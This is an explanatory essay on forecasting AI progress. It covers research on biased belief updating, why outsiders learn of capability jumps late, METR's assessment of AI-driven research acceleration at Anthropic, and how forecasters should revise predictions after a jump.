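Other experiments tested how people respond to evidence. In an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards (1968), one bag contains 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people say the chance that this is the mostly red bag is between 70% and 80%. The correct answer is about 97%, because each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue one divides them by 7/3, so four extra reds make the odds about 30 to 1. Edwards used the term "conservatism" for this tendency to revise too little.

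Massey and Wu (2005) note in *Detecting Regime Shifts* that Edwards's own data contained an exception. People revised too much when the bags were nearly alike, which made the evidence very weak. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky suggested in 1992 that this happens because people pay more attention to how striking evidence is than to how reliable it is. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased 70% towards heads or 70% towards tails. Four heads in five flips look more convincing than 32 heads in 60, but the 60 flips are better evidence of a bias towards heads. They contain four more heads than tails, which makes that bias 97% likely, while the five flips contain three more, which makes it 93% likely. By analogy, a single spectacular AI demonstration might persuade people more than small gains on many tests.

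Anchoring can also keep revisions small. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel clearly had nothing to do with the question. A benchmark's current score is a much more sensible starting point, but it might hold forecasts down in the same way. One participant in the Hypermind contests recalled that the site plotted current scores and suspected that this lowered the forecasts of less informed people. This remains a guess, because nobody compared forecasters who saw the scores with forecasters who didn't.

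The last of these errors is giving ranges that are too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 2% of the answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 42.6% did. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) manipulated this excessive certainty, called overprecision, in a preregistered experiment and found that it made people update less.

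There is direct evidence on whether AI forecasters are overconfident, and most of it is reassuring. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey gave 80% intervals for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result on each of the five benchmarks, an average of about 81%, but only 58% of the intervals for AI companies' revenue did. Respondents' uncertainty about benchmarks was about right overall, but they were much too sure about revenue. This evidence is weaker than the number of intervals suggests, because everyone was forecasting the same few results.

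### Detecting a change of regime

Massey and Wu studied a problem much like deciding whether a trend has broken. Their participants watched a computer draw balls from one of two bins. It started with a bin of mostly red balls, and before each draw there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. After each draw, participants stated the probability that the switch had already happened.

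The correct answer depends on the balls drawn, how different the bins are, and how likely a switch is. Suppose the red bin is 60% red, the blue bin is 40% red, and the chance of a switch before each draw is 2%. If the first ball is blue, the probability that the computer has switched is 3%. If the bins are instead 90% and 10% red and the chance of a switch is 20%, the probability after a blue first ball is 69%.

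In the first study, 40 people recruited at the University of Chicago each judged 18 sequences of ten balls. The screen always showed the bins' contents and the chance of a switch, but participants underused this information. Massey and Wu fitted a model to the answers and found that people acted as if a 2% chance of switching were about 3.4% and a 20% chance were about 10%. Participants were similarly insensitive to how different the bins were. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, because people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produces it.

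System neglect tends to make people revise too little after a blue ball when the system is unstable and the signals are precise, because a large revision is then warranted. They are more likely to revise too much in a stable system with noisy signals, where the same ball should change their estimate very little. The hypothesis is only about the difference between these settings, so it would still hold if people revised too little in all of them. They nearly did in the first study, where the typical revision after a blue ball was too small in eleven of the twelve combinations of bins and switching chances.

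The second study tested whether random mistakes could explain the pattern. If the correct answer is close to 100%, for example, nearly all wrong answers will be too low. Massey and Wu therefore chose sequences of six balls for which the correct answer was between about 40% and 60%, in very different systems. Three red balls followed by three blue ones gave a 41% chance of a switch in a stable, noisy system. Two reds followed by blue, red, blue and red gave about the same chance in an unstable, precise system. The pattern remained, and 29 of the 32 participants mostly erred in the predicted directions.

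In the third study, 50 students guessed the colour of each ball before seeing it and earned nine cents for every correct guess. The best strategy was to start guessing blue once the chance that the next ball would come from the blue bin passed 50%. On average, students first guessed blue when that chance was 11% in the most stable and noisy system, and 90% in the most unstable and precise one.

The students also changed their guesses 42% more often than they should have, while the participants who stated probabilities in the first study mostly revised too little. Massey and Wu suggest this is because people can adjust a probability slightly but have to switch completely when they change a guess about a colour. If this is the reason, a forecaster who must announce whether a trend has broken may overreact more than one who only updates a probability.

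To apply the theory to AI, a forecaster has to judge how stable AI trends are and how precise the results are. The jump from 7% to 50% on MATH was a clear signal, so people probably underreacted to it if AI trends change often. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was a noisy signal, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so people could more easily overinterpret it. But nobody tells forecasters how likely a trend is to change, and the evidence conflicts. AI Impacts found that a typical technological trend has a large, clear break about once in a thousand years, while Epoch found a change of pace on three of four AI measures within a few years. Without agreement on this likelihood, nobody can use the theory to show after the fact that AI forecasters neglected it.

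### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that conservatism had seemed nearly universal partly because researchers had mostly used strong evidence. A survey of the field listed 500 experimental conditions of the standard two-option kind. In those where participants saw a single signal, it was always strong enough that it should have moved a 50% belief to at least 60%.

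Augenblick and colleagues tested evidence with a much wider range of strengths. They told 500 people that a computer had picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability. Participants saw how many diamonds and spades each deck contained, saw one card drawn from the chosen deck, and stated the chance that the deck was green. If 55% of the green deck and 45% of the purple deck are diamonds, drawing a diamond should raise the chance of green from 50% to 55%. Each person judged up to twelve such cards, and accurate answers improved their odds of a larger bonus.

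The researchers measured the strength of a card by the log-odds of the correct answer, using natural logarithms. In Augenblick and colleagues' 2023 version, the curve that best fitted people's answers was:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The curve gives these typical answers:

| Correct answer | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 75% | 72% |
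| 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 88% |

People treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. Overreaction gave way to underreaction at a card strength of about 64%. In percentage points, the overreactions were tiny and the underreactions several times larger, so overreaction to weak evidence matters mainly when people see a lot of it. Even then, the effects may not add up, because participants who saw three cards at once gave the combined evidence too little weight.

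Augenblick and colleagues attribute the pattern to uncertainty about how strong a piece of news is. People usually know which way the news should move their beliefs, but not how far. Someone with no idea how strong it is will treat it as moderately strong, and so revise too much when it is weak and too little when it is strong. A rough idea of its strength reduces the error but does not remove it. The explanation assumes that people notice the news and understand its direction, so it does not cover weak evidence that they ignore.

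The pattern also appeared in more familiar settings. In one experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning before and after it scored. They overreacted to early baskets, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to late ones, which are much stronger evidence. The researchers also studied betting on about 260,000 sporting events and roughly twenty years of options on the S&P 500 share index. They compared how much prices moved with how much uncertainty disappeared, and found signs of overreaction when the outcome was far off and underreaction when it was near.

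A new AI model may be weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2040 but strong evidence about a benchmark score six months away. A forecaster could therefore revise her AGI date too much and her benchmark forecast too little after the same release. This is an inference, but it fits the many short-range benchmark forecasts that were too low.

With practice, participants reduced their overreaction to weak signals faster than their underreaction to strong ones. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, the weight they put on weak signals fell by 0.074 per round, while the weight on strong signals rose by only 0.008. The comparison is not quite even, because they had more overreaction to correct than underreaction. Still, an experienced forecaster may have learned to ignore minor news without learning to make large revisions when they are warranted.

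Participants also chose their evidence badly when they could buy cards before guessing. Most paid for at least one card that was too weak to be worth its price, but when the cards were strong enough to justify buying all three, 81% bought fewer. A forecaster who reads every product announcement but never studies a careful evaluation may be making the same mistake.

### What AI forecasters said about their reasoning

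Some AI Digest respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI compared the explanations with the results. These explanations are the most direct evidence of how forecasters were thinking, but only a few dozen people gave them, and their stated reasons may not be what led to their forecasts.

The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 points too low, and Epoch identified two likely causes. Some respondents said the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from earlier scores. This resembles what psychologists call case-based judgement, in which people focus on the particular case and pay little attention to how similar cases turned out. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny. Better extrapolation would not have corrected this second error, because it was about how companies would behave.

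Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Epoch doubts that expected under-reporting explains this, since it would have lowered their forecasts for the other risk ratings too. A model could receive the higher rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by meaningfully helping someone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch thinks they were right. But respondents did not expect a model to meet the second condition either, and OpenAI's later models did.

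The revenue error had two parts of about equal size. The survey's outdated starting figure made the median forecast too low by a factor of about 1.4. The forecast was too low by another factor of 1.4 because it implied growth of only 3.4 times from that figure, compared with the actual 4.8. Respondents who used the survey's figure were trusting bad information rather than anchoring on an irrelevant number. Confusion between annualised and full-year revenue probably mattered less, since only two of the 33 written explanations clearly referred to the full year.

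Some respondents misunderstood the tests. On OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, the more cautious forecasters thought the tasks required skill with images, which language models often lack, but systems could do many of the tasks without a graphical interface. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the maximum scores on its seven tasks.

Good reasons did not guarantee an accurate forecast either. People who expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that developers were training for the benchmark, that its tasks suited reasoning models, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing. Epoch thinks all three arguments were broadly right, but the median forecast was seven points too high.

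In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters initially failed to take account of Minerva because they hadn't seen its result, so they could not have been underreacting to it. By a later stage, at least one forecaster was citing the earlier miss on MATH as a warning not to underestimate progress. The superforecasters' revised forecasts were still too low, as one would expect if people underreact to strong signals. But without an agreed standard for how much they should have revised, it is impossible to say how much of the remaining error came from revising too little.

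Jacob Steinhardt's review of his 2022 forecasts shows that even a careful explanation can be incomplete. He had listed ways systems might improve on the MATH benchmark and expected only some of them to happen, but most did. He had also forgotten that new models would be trained on more data. Even so, his forecast was slightly too high, partly because he had not considered that the next model to set a record might have less specialised mathematical training than Minerva.

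### Superforecasters and the status quo

Superforecasters often start from the status quo, asking what will happen if nothing important changes, and then adjust. This works well on most subjects, as the success of the no-change rule in the Persuasion Tournament suggests. But benchmark records cannot fall, so a forecaster who starts from the current record and adjusts too little will always forecast too low.

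The superforecasters gave lower probabilities than the specialists to all four AI results in that tournament. But the specialists knew more about AI, which could explain the difference equally well. The superforecasters' record on other questions is mixed. They expected too much progress on hydrogen prices and carbon removal, but their low expectations for novices in the virus-laboratory trial made them more accurate than the virologists.

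In one case, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with a baseline that superforecasters set in 2024. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that these dates do not mean superforecasters were especially impressed by AI. The company has an interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its argument draws on the reasons given in the full survey report. Some superforecasters thought AI would pass the test early because many of the test's questions involve weather, sports or financial data. Others noted that researchers test several systems every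 two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck. The superforecasters knew the subject well, and they forecast the score separately from the ability it was supposed to measure.

A habit of expecting little change probably contributed to the forecasting errors of 2022, but nobody has separated its effect from that of a lack of knowledge. Researchers could do this by giving superforecasters and AI specialists the same briefing on recent results, then checking whether the superforecasters still predicted less progress.

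### Overreaction and reasons for caution

The clearest evidence of overreaction among AI forecasters comes from the AI Digest survey's FrontierMath forecasts. According to Epoch AI, the median among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% below the result, while the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high. The overall median of 40% almost exactly matched the result because the errors of the two groups nearly cancelled out. Epoch's analyst had also expected the score to pass 50% and later concluded that he had reacted too strongly to o3.

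Some of this apparent overreaction may come from differences in how the scores were measured. The starting score of about 24% was OpenAI's own, while the final result used Epoch's evaluations, which often give lower scores. The best score Epoch recorded for o3 was 18.7%. A forecaster who added the right amount of improvement to OpenAI's figure would therefore have predicted too high a final score.

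Companies have also acted on false signs of change. Massey and Wu describe how Xerox saw Japanese semiconductor manufacturers moving to an X-ray-based method in the late 1980s and shifted significant resources to it, but the expected change never came. The bicycle maker Schwinn made the opposite mistake in the late 1970s, when it dismissed mountain bikes as a fad, and the decision was hurting the company by the late 1980s.

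Repeated news may mislead people more than a single surprise. In *A model of investor sentiment*, Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny (1998) start from evidence that share prices underreact to individual announcements, such as company earnings, but overreact to a series of good or bad news. Their model produces both errors. If AI forecasters behave like investors, they may underreact to the first jump and then, after several more, expect the fast pace to last longer than it will.

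Other research suggests that the direction of the error can be hard to predict. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) attributes both underreaction and overreaction to limited attention. If people neglect one relevant feature of the evidence, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If they neglect several, they may overreact to both. A model release has many relevant features, including the choice of tasks, the computing power used and who ran the tests, so results from simple card experiments may not apply to model releases.

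A slow revision may also be the right one. Hong, Stein and Yu note that a simple forecasting model takes less effort to use and can be the better choice when a forecaster has to estimate its parameters from data. Schonger and Sele (2021) point out in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most exponential processes have some limit on how large they can get, so a curve that levels off may be better for long-range forecasts.

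Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that AI has moved to a faster trend. A new model then gets a result that is three times as likely on the faster trend as on the old one. She should raise her probability to about 14%. A second such result should raise it to 32%, and a third result should raise it to 59%. These figures assume that the results are independent. Three high benchmark scores from the same model are much weaker evidence, since one unusually large training run could have produced them all.

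## Why outsiders learn of a jump late

Companies train the most capable AI systems in private, and months can pass between the end of a training run and the first public result. During those months, forecasters outside the company may unknowingly extrapolate from a trend that no longer holds.

### From a training run to a public forecast

A company's employees usually get a new model before anyone else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts code output per employee and marks the start of internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June 2026. Outsiders learned of the model in April, when Anthropic announced the preview.

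A fixed delay leaves outsiders further behind when progress speeds up. Suppose outsiders always get a model four months after employees do. If the best models gain 15 points a year on some index, outsiders are 5 points behind. If the pace doubles, the same delay puts them 10 points behind. They also see no sign of the faster pace for its first four months, and then need several more results to tell it apart from a one-time jump.

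People who learn a result early usually have to keep it confidential. One participant in a forecasting tournament knew GPT-4's score months early and recused himself. If he had stayed, an unusually confident forecast might have given the score away. But without him, the tournament's combined forecast could not reflect what he knew.

Companies also choose which results to publish and how to describe them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read both versions, calculated that one of the private indicators implied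 an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording was compatible with its estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close to two the estimate was.

Even a published number can be hard to interpret. When Anthropic reported that its employees felt four times as productive with Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was, how long people spent answering it, and whether the company believed the answer. METR (2026) found problems with another survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that its models were not close to automating research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other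 evidence.

Testing can understate what a model can do. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A company that can run ten attempts and recognise the right answer gets much more out of the model than a single-attempt test suggests. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

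Outsiders also learn of a jump late when tests have become too easy. In August, Anthropic said that its most concrete task-based tests were beginning to miss further improvement (Benzinga, 2026). In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) described the same problem with publicly available models.

Reviewing and publishing the results takes more time. METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report and the review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic had announced the stronger Mythos Preview a month before the review came out, so the review did not apply to the company's best model at the time. The next review took about as long. On 5 November METR assessed Anthropic's claims about the models the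 company had on 15 July, 113 days earlier.

Summaries of the whole field are slower still. The International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added interim updates in 2025. That October, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* introduced an article in which Bengio and two colleagues explained that progress had been too rapid to wait for the next yearly report. Reviewers still have to wait for companies to disclose their results, so more frequent updates shorten only the delay after disclosure.

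Outsiders can try to work out what is happening from the figures companies do release, as Kwa (2026) did when he estimated researchers' uplift from Anthropic's code output. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed with him. His estimate assumed that the new code was as good and concise as the old, but Anthropic warned that its code counts almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

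METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the public a more direct view. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether bottlenecks might soon slow progress.

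Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with records of training compute and of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. METR also saw staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own, and it interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

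METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to METR, Anthropic had made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR would not have expected this acceleration, because research usually brings diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. It had thought that a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase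 in some other input.

The estimate varies with the method. For each factor, the last column below shows how many months ahead of its old trend Anthropic would be after a year at the faster rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with before | Lead over the old trend after a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) | About 12 months (4 to 24) |
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | About 11 months (6 to 22) |
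| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1 to 23 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | About 5 months |

The confidence interval for the main analysis allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the wider range, from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty. An index of this kind has no natural unit, so the size of a gain depends on how far apart in difficulty an analyst assumes the tasks to be. If she assumes wide gaps between the hardest tasks, solving a few more of them counts as a large advance. Most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well, so analysts could not use the data to choose among them.

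METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

### What the unreleased models added

Someone who saw only the released models could have interpreted the same rise as a one-time jump at Mythos rather than a change of pace. Zvi acknowledges that the public data were compatible with that interpretation.

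METR's data included three newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Models 2, 3 and 4, and says their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. To put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, METR dated them by the day most employees got access. The newer models improved on Mythos at faster than the old rate. After a one-off step, progress should have returned to the old rate, so this result made a lasting change of pace more plausible.

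The estimate changed less than its interpretation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document released with the model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said its own figure was higher because it included the new unreleased models.

A one-off jump may still account for part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in several ways. A version with a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the data quite well. dprkay agreed that METR had refuted a jump alone. But if the combined version is right, a forecaster who extends the 1.9 rate will predict too much progress, because she will treat part of a one-off jump as a permanent speedup.

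dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 had the same dates as public models, and suspected that they were different versions of the same underlying systems. In that case, METR had fewer independent results than the number of points on its chart suggests.

### The cause of the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but other causes are harder to rule out. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

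METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR stressed that its 80% figure was a judgement with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

The interviews showed how AI might be helping. One researcher said that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments were never run. With AI's help, the staff now tested many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. AI mostly helped by assisting people, though employees described early signs of more independent work.

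Employees' estimates of their own productivity were much higher than METR's estimate for the company. In Slack polls, people used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster the best internal model made them. The average in October was about twelve times as fast, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a speedup for individuals is not the same as a speedup for the company. If half of a research project is work that AI can speed up and half is waiting for experiments to finish, doing the first half twelve times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast. The polls could therefore be accurate and still be compatible with METR's estimate, although METR did not calculate its estimate this way.

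METR also saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

### How far outsiders can check the estimate

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, while METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This leaves readers with a chart of benchmark scores and METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

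Despite the redactions, outsiders can check whether the published scores bend upwards, as dprkay did. But they have far less evidence for judging why the scores bend, so they should give the 80% figure less weight. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would therefore not have settled the question, but other researchers could have argued for a different reading.

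Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can grade. Real research also requires choosing what to investigate and deciding what an ambiguous result means, and AI may be improving more slowly at these. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, too, says it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

The comparison period is another weakness. METR warned that Anthropic's models might have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. If so, part of the later speed-up was a return to a normal pace. METR also said its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

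### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, responded the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He summarised METR's view as being that AI alone could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model, but that development might accelerate further.

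McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that a full explanation of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the costs. The safety argument is reasonable if the missing evidence describes techniques that competitors could copy. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

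He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said that this model had not met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, in an amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. On 30 November Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future.

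### Incentives to delay or exaggerate

Developers have reasons both to hide rapid progress and to advertise it. McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one reason for the redactions. METR concluded that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The motive for the August wording is unknown. Anthropic had planned to strengthen its security and its monitoring of AI development by the time AI doubled its pace of progress. Its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A company in that position might prefer an estimate just below two. But there is no evidence that such a preference affected the report, and honest uncertainty about a figure so close to two could also explain the wording.

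Anthropic's stock-market listing gave it a reason to make its progress look impressive. In June, days after filing to go public, it published figures showing that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware noted that all the figures were self-reported and unaudited. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report appeared.

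The timing does not show that Anthropic exaggerated. McCandlish said the work with METR had begun earlier in the year, and METR reached its own conclusions. The August report came three months before the listing and understated progress, whereas a company interested only in impressing investors would have overstated it. The June figures are unverified but could be accurate.

Tech Trenches describes another ambiguous case, in which Anthropic's October prospectus described a delay of more than a month in training a new model as a risk to investors. After the company's shares were listed, Amodei presented a delay of at least six weeks as a safety measure. Tech Trenches accepts that some part of the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that only Anthropic can confirm the dates. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of Amodei's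 announcement. That is weak evidence of whether investors welcomed the delay, because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Zvi agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it does not.

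Suspicion of companies can distort forecasts, and it probably did in the AI Digest survey, where some respondents expected developers to hide high cybersecurity scores.

Evaluation and forecasting groups have their own interests. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but according to its *Featured Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to measure model use. A group in this position might soften its criticism to keep that access. METR's record offers some evidence against this. In May it wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion of the company's February risk report, and three months later Anthropic gave it access that METR called unprecedented.

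Safety organisations may also have the opposite incentive, since an alarming result can bring them attention and donations. METR initially doubted that there had been a large acceleration, so its staff are less likely to have found one just because they were looking for it. Forecasters who have publicly predicted rapid or slow progress also have reputations to protect. We can only guess how much these pressures affect published forecasts.

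There is even less evidence about government agencies. They depend heavily on the companies they might need to regulate, because developers have supplied most of the public information about the technology and its risks. The Trump administration has encouraged those developers to police themselves. An agency that relies on voluntary cooperation may hesitate to challenge a company, and officials who oppose slowing AI down may be reluctant to look for an acceleration. Both could plausibly explain why officials recognize a jump late, but no documented case here supports either. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Zvi supports the idea. A subpoena could give legislators the unredacted report without publishing the details that McCandlish wants to keep from competitors.

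## How forecasters changed their predictions after a jump

After a jump, a forecaster has to decide how far to move her predictions. If she moves them too little, the next system will surprise her too, but if she moves them too far, a lucky result or a one-off step may distort all her later forecasts. Several groups have published dated forecasts for long enough to show how far they moved theirs, and often whether new evidence or a new method led to the change.

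### How far one result should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that METR's time horizon is doubling every seven months and a 30% chance that it is doubling every four. Over six months, she expects 0.86 doublings on the slower trend and 1.5 on the faster one. She then observes 1.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives her new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result on the faster trend ÷ chance of the result on the slower trend)

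The answer depends on how noisy the measurement is. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the result is about 2.3 times as likely on the faster trend, and her belief in that trend rises from 30% to about 50%. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the result is about 27 times as likely on the faster trend, and her belief rises to about 92%. Two people who start with the same beliefs and see the same result can end up 42 points apart because one trusts the measurement more.

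METR's estimates for the best models are noisier than either of these. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from about 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. With that much noise, her belief in the faster trend would rise only from 30% to 35%. She would probably learn more than this suggests, because some of the error comes from METR's choice of tasks and affects successive models in the same way.

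Even with a precise measurement, she cannot know whether the faster pace will last. Suppose she initially gives 60% to the slower trend, 30% to the faster one and 10% to a level shift that would also produce 1.5 doublings. With the smaller amount of noise, the result lowers the slower trend to 5% and raises the faster trend to 71% and the level shift to 24%. The faster trend is still three times as likely as the level shift because the result was equally likely under both. She needs results from later systems to distinguish them.

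A modest change in a forecaster's probabilities can move her median date by many years. For example, she might think there is a 45% chance that AI takes over AI research before 2029 and a 55% chance that an obstacle delays this until at least 2045, so her median is 2045 or later. If she then sees evidence that is one and a half times as likely without the obstacle as with it, she should raise the 45% to 55%, which brings her median forward by more than sixteen years.

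### Why revisions should be hard to predict

A forecaster who expects to raise her probability next month should raise it now. Her current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one.

She need not move up and down equally often, however. Suppose she gives full automation of AI research by 2028 a 10% chance and thinks it would take a breakthrough, which she considers 10% likely in the next year. A breakthrough would raise her forecast to 55%, and a year without one would lower it to 5%. The probability-weighted average is still 10%, but she will probably move down. Forecast dates also move later while nothing happens, because each uneventful year rules out the earliest possibilities. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates is therefore more suspicious than a run of small delays.

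Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists the median dates that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every mental task. His median was about 2060 in 2021. Five revisions then moved it earlier, to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031. He moved it back to 2033 in July and 2035 in January 2026. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the first five would all go in the same direction about one time in sixteen, so the run is mild evidence that he was revising too little each time.

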